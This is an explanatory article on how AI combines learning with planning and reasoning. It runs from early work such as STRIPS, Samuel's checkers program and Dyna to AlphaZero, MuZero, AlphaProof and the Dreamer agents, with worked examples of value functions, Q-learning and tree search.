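# Combining learning with planning and reasoning in AI, and whether it needs new algorithms

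## What do learning, planning and reasoning mean in AI?

In artificial intelligence, a program learns when it changes its behaviour in response to data, such as labelled photographs or the results of its own past games. It plans when it works out the consequences of its possible actions before choosing one. Reasoning is a broader term for deriving any result through intermediate steps, as in a proof or a long multiplication. Human skill combines all three. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a standard textbook on learning by trial and error, give the example of a chess master who chooses a move both by thinking through replies and counter-replies and by an immediate feeling for which positions are good. AI researchers at first pursued these two abilities largely separately, and they have spent several decades working out how to combine them.

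### The decision problem

Research on learning and research on planning share a way of describing the task, called a Markov decision process. An agent (the program that acts) takes an action in some state, and its environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020), a survey of methods that combine planning with learning, lists the components as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

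The discount, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. A reward rₖ that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k. The agent tries to maximise its return, which is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Planning researchers often frame the same problem as minimising cost, which only changes the sign of the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a textbook whose later chapters cover drone networks and language models that reason, still builds on the same states, actions, rewards and discount.

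A policy is a rule, usually learned, that maps a situation directly to an action. A value function estimates the total future reward to expect from a situation, which can be high even when the situation gives no immediate reward, because good situations regularly follow it. A model, or world model, predicts what follows from an action. Programmers can supply it, as with the rules of chess, or the program can learn it from data. Some models list every possible outcome with its probability, while others produce only one outcome at a time and are often much easier to get. Sutton and Barto give the example of adding up a dozen dice, where it is easy to write a program that simulates the roll but harder to work out the probability of every possible sum. *Model-Based RL*, a set of lecture slides from McGill University, loosely compares the value function to intuition, the model to thinking and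 the policy to habit.

Planning is using a model to choose or improve actions by computing their consequences before acting. Most planners search through many candidate action sequences and keep the best. A program can plan for its current situation just before it acts (decision-time planning), or it can use simulated experience from the model to train a policy or value function ahead of time. Moerland and colleagues define a model as reversible access to the environment. In the real world, an agent must continue from wherever its last action led, but with a model it can return to the same state and try a different action any number of times.

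Reinforcement learning is learning from trial and error to obtain more reward. Some methods use a model, and those that don't are called model-free.

An early program by Cordell Green shows how reasoning relates to planning, because it turned planning into theorem proving. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) describe it in *STRIPS*, a technical note on a planner for a robot. To get a box B to a place b, Green's program tried to prove the statement "there exists a state in which B is at b". If the proof is constructive, meaning that it produces the state instead of only showing that one exists, the state comes out as a chain of actions applied to the starting situation, and this chain is the plan. So planning is reasoning whose conclusion is a course of action and whose intermediate steps are the consequences of actions. Nilsson and Fikes judged Green's approach grossly inefficient because a single search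 had to both find which situations the actions lead to and prove what is true within each one. Their own program kept the theorem prover for questions about one situation and used a separate search to move between situations. Today's reasoning language models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering, also reason in this broad sense, whether or not the steps amount to a plan.

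### Four rooms in a row

Suppose four rooms lie in a row, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, with a door between neighbouring rooms. Entering room 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. Every other move gives a reward of 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. A single move from room 3 earns the reward, so room 3 is worth 1. Moving right from room 2 gives no reward and leads to room 3, so room 2 is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Room 1 is one step further back, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The best policy is to always move right.

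The arithmetic follows a general rule called the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to, averaged over the possible outcomes if chance plays a part. A planner with a map of the rooms can apply the rule without moving. It sets every value to 0, then repeatedly sweeps through the rooms, giving each one the value of its better door. Room 3's value is correct after the first sweep, room 2's after the second, and room 1's after the third.

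A model-free learner has no map. One of the simplest, Q-learning, stores a number Q for each room and door and corrects the number after each real move:

Q(room, door) ← Q(room, door) + α × [reward + γ × (best Q in the next room) − Q(room, door)]

The step size α sets how far each experience shifts the old estimate. If all the numbers start at 0, the first run from room 1 to room 4 changes only the number for the last move, because every earlier move led to a room whose numbers were still 0. Even if α is 1 and the learner walks straight to the reward every time, it takes three runs for the reward to change a number for room 1. The learner's numbers eventually agree with the planner's values, provided it has also tried the doors on the left often enough.

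Now the reward moves to room 1. Entering that room gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and room 4 becomes an ordinary room with one door leading back.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value when room 4 pays | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | run ends |
| Value when room 1 pays | run ends | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The planner changes the reward on its map, sweeps three times, and goes left. To find out that the reward has moved, it only needs to visit rooms 1 and 4 once each, or someone can edit the map for it.

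The learner has a harder time. If it starts in room 3 with α at 0.1 and always takes the door with the higher number, it compares 1 for going right with 0.81 for going left and walks into room 4. Room 4 has no history, so its own number starts at 0. The learner gets no reward there and lowers the 1 to 0.9. Only on the third such trip does the number for going right fall below the number for going left, to about 0.75. The learner then goes left into room 2, where the stored numbers are 0.9 for right and 0.729 for left, so it turns back. The old values keep one another high, and each changes only when the learner makes that move. As Sutton and Barto explain, a model-free agent has to go to a state and act from it, possibly many times, before its choice there changes.

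### What each side lacks

Psychologists have used the same method on real animals. Sutton and Barto describe an experiment, published by Adams and Dickinson in 1981, in which rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then, with the lever out of reach, the experimenters let the rats eat pellets freely and injected some of the rats with a substance that made them sick. When the rats could reach the lever again, it no longer delivered pellets. The injected rats pressed it less from the start, although no rat had ever been sick after pressing it. They seem to have combined two facts, that the lever gives pellets and that pellets are bad, as a planner would. In a follow-up, Adams varied the amount of training. After being made sick in the same way, rats trained with 100 rewarded presses pressed much less, while rats trained with 500 pressed about as often as before, apparently because the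 longer training had produced a habit. Planning is the widely accepted explanation for the first result, but some psychologists think model-free learning can also explain it.

The weakness of a learned policy, as the overtrained rats show, is that it fits the conditions in which it was learned. It is fast, though, because acting on it takes one look-up or one pass through a neural network, with no simulation. Planning adapts as soon as the model does, but every decision takes computation, and the amount grows steeply the further ahead the planner looks. In backgammon, where each turn involves a dice roll and then a choice of moves, Sutton and Barto put the effective branching factor at about 400. Looking three turns ahead means considering about 400 × 400 × 400, or 64 million, positions. A program with a good learned value function can choose a move by scoring only the 20 or so positions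 it could move to.

Planning also needs a model. The rulebook serves as one for board games, but nobody can write such rules for a kitchen or a negotiation. A planner with a wrong model usually computes a poor plan.

Planning and learning also differ in what they store. Moerland and colleagues observe that planners typically keep a local solution, which covers the states around the current one, and discard it after use, so they have to repeat the work if the same state comes up again. Learners keep a global solution, which is a policy or value function for every state. The survey therefore defines model-based reinforcement learning as any method that both uses a model and stores a global solution. AlphaZero, the game-playing program that searches ahead using the rules of the game and also keeps a learned policy and value function, is an example.

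The case for combining learning with planning is simple. Learning could supply the model that planning needs and the quick judgements that keep its search short, and planning could supply flexibility. Working out the details of the combination is difficult, partly for historical reasons.

### Two traditions

Symbolic planning grew out of logic. In 1970, Nilsson and Fikes described a program they were still coding for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that had to find its way around and rearrange objects. The program used logical statements to describe the world, including where the robot and each box were. Each action the robot could take, called an operator, had a precondition that must hold before it applies, a list of statements to add to the description afterwards, and a list to delete. Going from a to b deletes "the robot is at a" and adds "the robot is at b". The program assumed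 that anything on neither list was unchanged, so it didn't have to prove repeatedly that a box stays put while the robot moves. To find a plan, it compared the current description with the goal, looked for an operator that would reduce the difference, and made that operator's precondition its next subgoal. A symbolic planner of this kind can chain operators in an order that nobody has shown it. But people had to write every precondition and effect by hand, and the 1970 design had no component for learning them.

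An early landmark of the learning tradition is a checkers program for the IBM 704. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that after 8 or 10 hours of machine time a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction, and a list of board features that might matter, but not their weights. The program looked at least three moves ahead in most positions, scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features such as the advantage in pieces, and worked backwards on the assumption that the opponent would always pick the reply worst for the machine. One way it learned was by saving positions it had met, along with the scores that look-ahead had given them. When a saved position turned up at the end of a three-move search, its score already reflected three moves of search, so the program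 was in effect searching six moves ahead. Samuel's program combined search with learning from the beginning, and Moerland and colleagues trace the principles of model-based reinforcement learning back to his work. Like the robot planner, it got the rules of its world from a programmer, but Samuel wanted experience to replace as much of the remaining hand-coding as possible, and he deliberately refused to give it standard openings or other human know-how. In his follow-up, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel wrote that the much-improved program still could not outplay checkers masters.

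### What counts as a new algorithm

The claim that AI needs new algorithms could mean at least three things, and the history of reinforcement learning has a clear example of each.

The narrowest meaning is a new learning rule or objective, either a new formula for adjusting the system or a new quantity for it to maximise. Temporal-difference learning is one such rule. A program that uses it to learn to judge board positions corrects each estimate towards the next one, by an amount proportional to reward + γ × (value of the next state) − (value of this state). The program therefore learns from every move, instead of waiting until the end of the game to correct all its estimates towards the final result. The Q-learning rule in the four rooms belongs to this family.

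An algorithm can also be new because it arranges existing components differently, without changing any formula. Dyna, which Sutton designed around 1990, is an example. A Dyna agent applies Q-learning to its real moves and keeps a table of what followed each action it has tried. Between real moves, it picks entries from the table at random and applies the same Q-learning rule to them, as if they had just happened. Sutton and Barto tested this in a maze of 47 squares. With Q-learning alone, the agent took about 25 runs to find a near-optimal route. With 5 simulated moves for each real one, it took about 5 runs, and with 50 it took 3. The conditions were favourable because the maze never changed and the table was always correct, but the test does isolate the effect of the arrangement.

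The last meaning is a new training recipe built from known parts. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro built TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, from temporal-difference learning and an ordinary multilayer neural network, and trained it on games it played against itself. The first games were close to random and could last hundreds or thousands of moves. After about 300,000 games, the program played roughly as well as the best earlier backgammon programs, including Tesauro's own Neurogammon, which had learned from experts' moves and used features designed specially for the game. The three meanings overlap. Tesauro later gave TD-Gammon those special features and then a search two or three steps deep, and adding a search at decision time is a change of arrangement.

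General intelligence here means the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of situations, including ones that neither the programmers nor the training data anticipated. In the four-room world, that would mean coping when the reward moves, even in places for which nobody has supplied a map. Researchers disagree sharply about whether this requires a learning rule or objective that nobody has found yet, or whether the known ones would be enough with a better arrangement of the components, or with a better training recipe and more computing power. Some accept that a new arrangement is necessary but deny that it requires a new learning rule.

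## How are learning and planning combined when the rules are known?

Learning and planning have worked together best in board games, where the rules provide a perfectly accurate model. The best-known programs come from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Its AlphaGo, which first learned to imitate human experts, defeated the European Go champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and used no human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Later that year, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero,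 which drops the parts specific to Go and also plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

Samuel's checkers program already learned from its own searches. AlphaZero links learning and search more tightly, because the results of its searches train the network that guides later searches.

### The network and the search

AlphaZero uses one neural network as both a policy and a value function. Given a board position, the network outputs a policy p, which gives a probability for every move, and a value v, a number between −1 and 1 that estimates how the game will end for the player to move.

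The network could play by itself, by always choosing its most probable move. AlphaZero instead uses it inside Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations a little at a time and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. The current position is the root of the tree and each branch is a move. For each move, the program stores a probability P (taken from the network), a count of how often the search has tried the move, and Q, the average value of the positions it has led to. A single simulation has four phases:

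1. Selection: starting at the root, the program repeatedly takes the move with the highest score, by a rule given below, until it reaches a position that it hasn't evaluated yet.
2. Expansion: it adds branches for the legal moves in that position.
3. Evaluation: it runs the network once on the position. The output p supplies the P of each new branch, and v becomes the value of the position.
4. Backup: it goes back along the path to the root, adds one to the count of every move on the way, and averages v into each Q, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.

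AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move of its training games, which took about 0.4 seconds, and AlphaZero ran 800. The original AlphaGo also used rollouts in the evaluation phase, playing the position out to the end with fast, crude moves, but AlphaGo Zero uses only v. After the simulations, the program usually plays the move with the most visits, though in training it often picks moves in proportion to their visits so that its games vary.

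Traditional chess engines assume that each side will always find its best reply, as Samuel's program did, and they skip branches that cannot affect the result. AlphaZero instead averages its evaluations of all the positions it has examined below a move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a neural network because the network's errors tend to cancel out, whereas the traditional method passes the largest error up to the root of the search tree. AlphaZero also examines only about 80 thousand positions a second in chess, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, then a champion chess engine.

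### Choosing between three moves

The selection rule has to balance two aims. The search should look more deeply at moves that have done well so far, but it should also check moves that it has hardly tried. AlphaGo Zero gives each move this score:

score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits)

"Total visits" is the number of visits to all moves from the position, "visits" is the number to the move being scored, and c is a constant that the programmers choose. The second term is an exploration bonus, which is large for a move that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried, and shrinks as visits to that move increase.

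Suppose the search has made 100 visits so far, so that the square root is 10:

| Move | Q | P | Visits | Score with c = 1 | Score with c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 80 | 0.574 | 0.611 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 19 | 0.550 | 0.625 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 |

With c = 1, A's bonus is 0.6 × 10 / 81, or about 0.074, and C's is 0.1 × 10 / 2, or 0.5. The rule picks A, because A's higher average outweighs C's larger bonus. With c = 1.5, it picks C, although C's only visit so far gave a value of 0. The choice switches from A to C at a c of about 1.17.

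With the lower setting, the search still returns to B and C. If the averages stayed the same, A would get the next 21 simulations, but its bonus would shrink while B's and C's grew, so the 22nd would go to B and the 28th to C. In a real search, the averages would change too. If the search found a strong reply on its second visit to C that it had missed on the first, C's Q would rise and the search would return to C sooner.

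### Why search can teach the network

Suppose the search stops after those 100 visits. The network gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their shares of the visits are 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01. The visit shares are also a policy, and usually a better one, because they take account of what happens after each move. By the search's estimates, choosing with the network's probabilities gives an average value of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.42, while choosing with the visit shares gives 0.476.

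AlphaZero trains the network to produce the second set of numbers straight away. It plays complete games against itself, searching before every move, and for each position it stores the visit shares π and the final result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It then adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + a small penalty on large network weights

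The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result of the game, and the second pulls the move probabilities towards the visit shares. In the example, a training step would raise A's probability and lower B's and C's. The next search starts from better probabilities and values, so it produces better visit shares, which become the next targets. DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero as becoming its own teacher. Without the results of finished games, the network would learn only from its own estimates, and nothing would stop it from reinforcing a mistake those estimates shared.

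Alternating between evaluating a policy and improving it is an old method called policy iteration. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) gives a more exact account of what the search contributes. It shows that the visit shares approximate the policy y that maximises

Σ y Q − λ × KL(p, y)

where KL is a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. The best policy under this formula favours moves with high values but pays a penalty for moving away from the network's probabilities. The weight λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(total visits), so the longer the search runs, the more it trusts its own findings over the network. For the three moves with c = 1, the exact solution is about 0.81, 0.17 and 0.02, which is close to the visit shares. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) adds an interpretation: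 the exact solution is the policy that makes the selection scores of all the moves equal.

This analysis also explains when visit shares make a poor training target. If a position has 30 legal moves and the search runs only 5 simulations, at least 25 moves get no visits, so the target treats a brilliant move among them the same as a blunder. A promising move discovered late in the search also has little effect on the visit shares. The 2020 paper therefore replaced the visit shares with the exact solution, and the modified program reliably outperformed the original on Atari video games and control tasks, most clearly when simulations were few.

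Training on the results of search produced a stronger Go player than training on human expert games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a second network, of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict the moves in a large collection of human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero, which learned through self-play, defeated it within the first 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero also learned about ladders, which are long forced chases across the board, only late in its training, whereas human beginners learn about them early.

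AlphaZero then repeated the result in three games, with almost the same settings. Over 100 games against each opponent, it beat the chess engine Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and beat Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion, with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. In Go it beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised AI chips and its chess and shogi opponents ran on ordinary processors, so the matches are not a clean comparison of algorithms. But AlphaZero had none of the game-specific knowledge, hand-tuned over decades, that the older engines depended on. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, calls it the first program to show that a game player can be both general and strong.

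By the previous section's distinctions, AlphaZero is mainly a new arrangement of existing methods. Tree search, deep networks, self-play and policy iteration all predate it, and both main terms of its loss are standard. Earlier researchers had trained a network on the results of tree search for Atari games, but their search didn't use the network, so the search never improved. AlphaGo Zero used the network to guide the search, so improving the network also improved the search. Better network designs also helped. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that a newer type of network raised playing strength by over 600 rating points, and that merging the separate policy and value networks into one added about 600 more.

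### How much search adds during play

AlphaGo Zero's ratings show that the program still needs to search even after its network has learned from millions of searches. The Elo scale rates players by their results against one another, and a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. In a tournament with 5 seconds per move, the full program was rated 5,185. The same network without search, playing its most probable move, was rated 3,055.

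Taken literally, the gap of 2,130 points would mean odds of more than 100,000 to 1 in favor of the program with search, although Elo predictions are unreliable over such large differences. The network was still strong without search. It came within 90 points of the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui, which searched using 176 graphics processors. The network had therefore learned much of what earlier searches found, but a new search of the current position still made its play far stronger.

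### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, could play chess without any search during play. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days. The transformer learned to predict these estimates, and it plays by scoring each legal move once and choosing the best.

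The largest model reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between programs, with ratings on a different scale from the Go ratings above. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method.

| Program | Searches during play? | Tournament Elo | Chess puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
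| AlphaZero, value only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Transformer of Ruoss and colleagues | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, policy only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The transformer solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search, and each solution required a sequence of correct moves. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in the training data, so memorization can't explain this result. A single pass through a network can therefore reproduce much of what a search would find, even in new positions.

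Every training label in the experiment came from an engine that searches, so the experiment doesn't show that strong chess can arise without search. The planning happened ahead of time, which makes it closer to background planning than to no planning. The experiment also doesn't show that search during play is unnecessary. The transformer stayed 412 points below the version of Stockfish that labeled its training data, and AlphaZero and Leela each gained more than 400 points from 400 simulations.

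Stockfish's labels gave every forced win a value of 100%, so the transformer could not distinguish a checkmate in three moves from one in five. In games, it sometimes switched between winning plans in completely winning positions and failed to win. Ruoss and colleagues therefore used Stockfish whenever the top five moves all scored above 99%. Against other programs on Lichess, the model's rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the difference, including that programs don't resign lost positions and may punish small tactical errors more severely.

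Ruoss and colleagues leave open whether a bigger network would close the gap or whether it would take a different design. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) raised the tournament rating by 234 points, but going on to 270 million added only 40. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by the team behind Leela, provides some evidence for a different design. It presents transformers adapted to chess, and Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that those similar in size to theirs play better with less computation. The paper also notes that Ruoss and colleagues were trying to copy a search algorithm into a network, not to build the strongest player. Researchers have separately examined the inner workings of such networks to find out whether they do some look-ahead internally.

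### From games to proofs

Searching for a formal proof resembles playing a one-player game. The position is what remains to be proved, a move is a step of reasoning, and a program can check whether each step is legal. Google DeepMind applied this idea to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each.

Its AlphaGeometry, published in January 2024, pairs a language model with a deduction engine. The engine applies rules of geometry to a diagram until it can derive nothing new. Many olympiad problems can't be solved this way without adding something to the diagram, such as a point or line that the problem doesn't mention. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, for example, it helps to add the midpoint of the third side, which splits the triangle into two matching halves. When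 the engine gets stuck, the language model suggests such an addition and the engine starts again with the larger diagram. The researchers trained the model on about 100 million artificial examples, which they made by generating random diagrams and using the engine to work out what was true of them. On 30 past olympiad problems, the engine alone solved 14 and the combination solved 25, slightly below the average for a human gold medallist. Useless suggestions from the model don't invalidate a proof, because only the engine draws conclusions.

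AlphaProof is closer to AlphaZero. It works in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A network proposes the next proof steps and estimates how promising the current state of the proof is, and a tree search uses both to look for a complete proof. Proofs that Lean accepts become training data. Since mathematicians have written few problems in Lean, DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements, many of them altered or imperfect versions of the originals. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates variations and trains on them before trying the original again.

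At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems and an improved AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Their combined score of 28 out of 42 was at silver-medal level, one point short of gold. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

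Since then, progress has come from systems both with and without formal proof checkers. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad with proofs checked in Lean. It combines a tree search over proof steps with a language model that drafts intermediate results in ordinary language. Language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI also solved five problems that year, writing their proofs in plain English with no formal checker.

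### What the method depends on

AlphaZero and AlphaProof rely on an exact simulator. AlphaZero uses the rules of the game to work out the position after each simulated move, to recognise the end of a game, and to score it. Plaat, Kosters and Preuss (2020) point out in *Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* that rules like these match the real problem perfectly, so a program can plan many steps ahead without its predictions becoming inaccurate. A model learned from data contains errors. In *Learning Discrete World Models for Heuristic Search*, Agostinelli and Soltani (2024) identify two problems that such a model can cause in a search: small errors build up from one step to the next, and the program may fail to recognise that it has returned to an earlier state, so it searches the same states repeatedly. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, uses the same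 kind of search with a model it has learned.

The goal also has to be clear. A finished game of Go has a winner, and Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. In most practical work people disagree about what a good result is, and even in mathematics no program can check whether a theorem was worth proving.

Checking must also be fast, because the method needs an enormous number of attempts. AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours and 44 million games, about 1,360 games a second, with 5,000 specialised chips generating them. A robot in a kitchen can't attempt a task nearly that often. Ordinary written reasoning often takes a lot of work to check, even though it is easy to produce, which is one reason researchers have found tree search harder to apply to language models than to games.

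## How can a system plan with a model it has learned?

If a planning program isn't given rules like those AlphaZero had, it has to learn its model from data. Its designers choose what the model predicts, such as the next image, the next reward, or a latent state (a learned, compressed description of the situation). They also choose whether the program plans just before each action or ahead of time, in the background.

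### Dyna

Dyna plans ahead of time. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton (1990) described it as a single process that alternates between the real world and a learned model of that world. The agent in the 47-square maze worked this way, applying Q-learning between real moves to moves replayed from its table of past results.

In the example of four rooms in a row, the reward is in room 4, the discount is 0.9 and the step size is 1. After the first walk from room 1 to room 4, Q-learning has learned only that the last move is worth 1. A Dyna agent has also stored the three moves in its table and can replay them. If it replays the move out of room 2, the value of that move becomes 0.9. If it then replays the move out of room 1, that move's value becomes 0.81. An agent that picks moves at random needs about six simulated moves on average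 to replay these two in the right order. The reward then affects the value of the move out of room 1 after one real walk instead of three.

When the reward moves to room 1, simulated moves lower the old values after one visit to the empty room 4. But these moves reflect only what the model has already learned, so the agent still has to enter room 1 to find the new reward.

*Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, Sutton's 1991 overview, describes an agent that does not plan between perceiving and acting. *Planning by Incremental Dynamic Programming*, from the same year, explains that this lets the agent react with minimal delay while planning gradually improves its reactions, which will eventually be optimal however much search that takes. When a task is too large for a table, a learned function must replace it, and Sutton considered the learning methods of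 the time a significant limitation. His 1990 results came from a navigation task. The later designs all use deep neural networks, which can learn from images.

### MuZero

MuZero plans before every move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, kept AlphaZero's tree search but replaced the rules inside it with a neural network made of three functions:

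- The representation function turns recent observations, such as board positions or the last 32 frames of a video game, into a latent state.
- The dynamics function takes a latent state and an action, and outputs a reward and the next latent state.
- The prediction function takes a latent state and outputs a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position.

The search starts from the latent state of the current situation. Whenever it tries a new move, it runs the dynamics function once to get the next latent state and the prediction function once to evaluate that state. MuZero still relies on the game's rules for a list of legal moves in the real position. It has no such list inside the search, but the network quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur.

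To train the network, MuZero takes a stretch of stored play, encodes the situation at its start, and feeds the actions that the program really took through the dynamics function for five steps. At the start and after each step it compares its predictions with three targets:

loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + a small penalty on large network weights

The reward target is the reward that actually arrived, and the policy target is the visit shares from the search at that later moment. The value target in board games is the final result. Atari games can last half an hour, so there MuZero uses the rewards of the next n steps plus the search's own estimate from that point:

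z = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₙ + γⁿν

Here u₁, u₂ and so on are the observed rewards and ν is the search's estimate n steps later.

MuZero's loss has no term for predicting images. Schrittwieser and colleagues argue that planning pixel by pixel takes too much computation in large problems, and that even latent models use most of their capacity on possibly irrelevant detail if they must reconstruct the image. Suppose each of the four rooms had a television showing random programmes. A model trained to predict images would use much of its capacity on the televisions, but predicting them wouldn't lower MuZero's loss. The latent state only has to lead to the right rewards, values and policies, so it doesn't have to match the true state of the world.

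The disadvantage is that such a model is specific to the task it was trained on. If room 4 has always held the reward, the loss doesn't train the network to represent things that would matter only if the reward were in room 1.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi. In Go it was slightly stronger, although its network did less computation for each position. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested it on 57 Atari video games, where methods without a model had led until then. On a scale where human testers score 100%, MuZero's median score was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best model-free program. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the games and used 20 billion frames of play, compared with R2D2's 37.5 billion. A version that searched old games again to get fresher training targets reached a median of 731% with only 200 million frames, while the best model-free result with that much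 data was 431%.

How much search helped during play depended on the game. In Go, MuZero kept improving when it searched for 10 seconds per move, about 100 times longer than in training, and it did as well as AlphaZero, which uses a perfect model. In Atari, the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there, and the policy alone already played well. Search also helped during training. On Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training method with Q-learning and removed the search, keeping the network size and amount of training the same. This version learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. So in Atari, search was most useful for training the network, which makes MuZero more like Dyna than its design suggests.

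### DreamerV3

The Dreamer programs, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, do all their planning during training. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented the third version, DreamerV3. It has three networks that learn while the agent acts in its environment: a world model, a policy (the "actor") and a value function (the "critic").

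The world model encodes each image as a latent state and learns to predict the next latent state from the current one and an action. It also predicts the reward and whether the run continues. Unlike MuZero's model, it has to reconstruct the image from the latent state. Without a requirement like this, the model could make prediction easy by encoding every image in the same way, and its latent states would contain no information. DreamerV3 also ignores errors in predicting the next latent state once they are small, so that training does not push the network to simplify its states any further.

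The actor and critic learn only from imagined rollouts. Each rollout starts from a remembered situation and runs for 16 steps, in which the actor picks actions and the world model supplies the consequences. The critic's training target for each step is

target = reward + γ × [(1 − λ) × estimated value + λ × target of the next step]

where λ sets how much to rely on the rollout instead of the critic's own estimate. The last step uses the critic's estimate alone. The actor learns to choose actions that lead to higher targets. When it acts in the real environment, it simply picks from its policy, without looking ahead.

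Sixteen steps is less than a second of play in Minecraft, a video game in which players explore a randomly generated world, gather materials and make tools. An experienced player takes about 20 minutes to find a diamond and must first obtain a series of other items, from wood to an iron pickaxe. An imagined rollout therefore almost never reaches the diamond. The value function has to link earlier progress to the diamond, by learning that having an iron pickaxe is valuable because diamonds have followed it.

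DreamerV3 was the first program to learn to find diamonds in Minecraft without recordings of human play or a hand-made sequence of lessons. Hafner and colleagues trained each agent on one graphics processor for nine days, and every agent found a diamond within 100 million steps. The researchers made the game somewhat easier by simplifying the crafting commands and letting the agent break blocks without holding a key down.

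DreamerV3 also did well on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, mazes and simulated robots, using the same settings for all of them. It outscored MuZero on Atari with a fraction of the computation. But on a benchmark that allows only two hours of play per game, EfficientZero, which searches before each move, had the best published scores. EfficientZero also restarted levels early to get more varied data, so the comparison doesn't show how much the searching helped.

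Hafner and colleagues then tested which signals DreamerV3's world model needs by stopping either image reconstruction or reward and value predictions from shaping its latent states. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction. MuZero had worked without reconstruction, but the two results are compatible because MuZero's model gets a rich training signal from its searches, and DreamerV3 has no such signal. Reconstruction also has the practical advantage that a model can learn it from recordings without rewards.

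### Dreamer 4

DreamerV3 learned from 1,400 hours of its own play. A robot that learned this way could do a lot of damage before it was fully trained. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, therefore set out to train their next program, Dreamer 4, to find diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. It had only 2,541 hours of recorded human play, with the players' mouse and keyboard actions.

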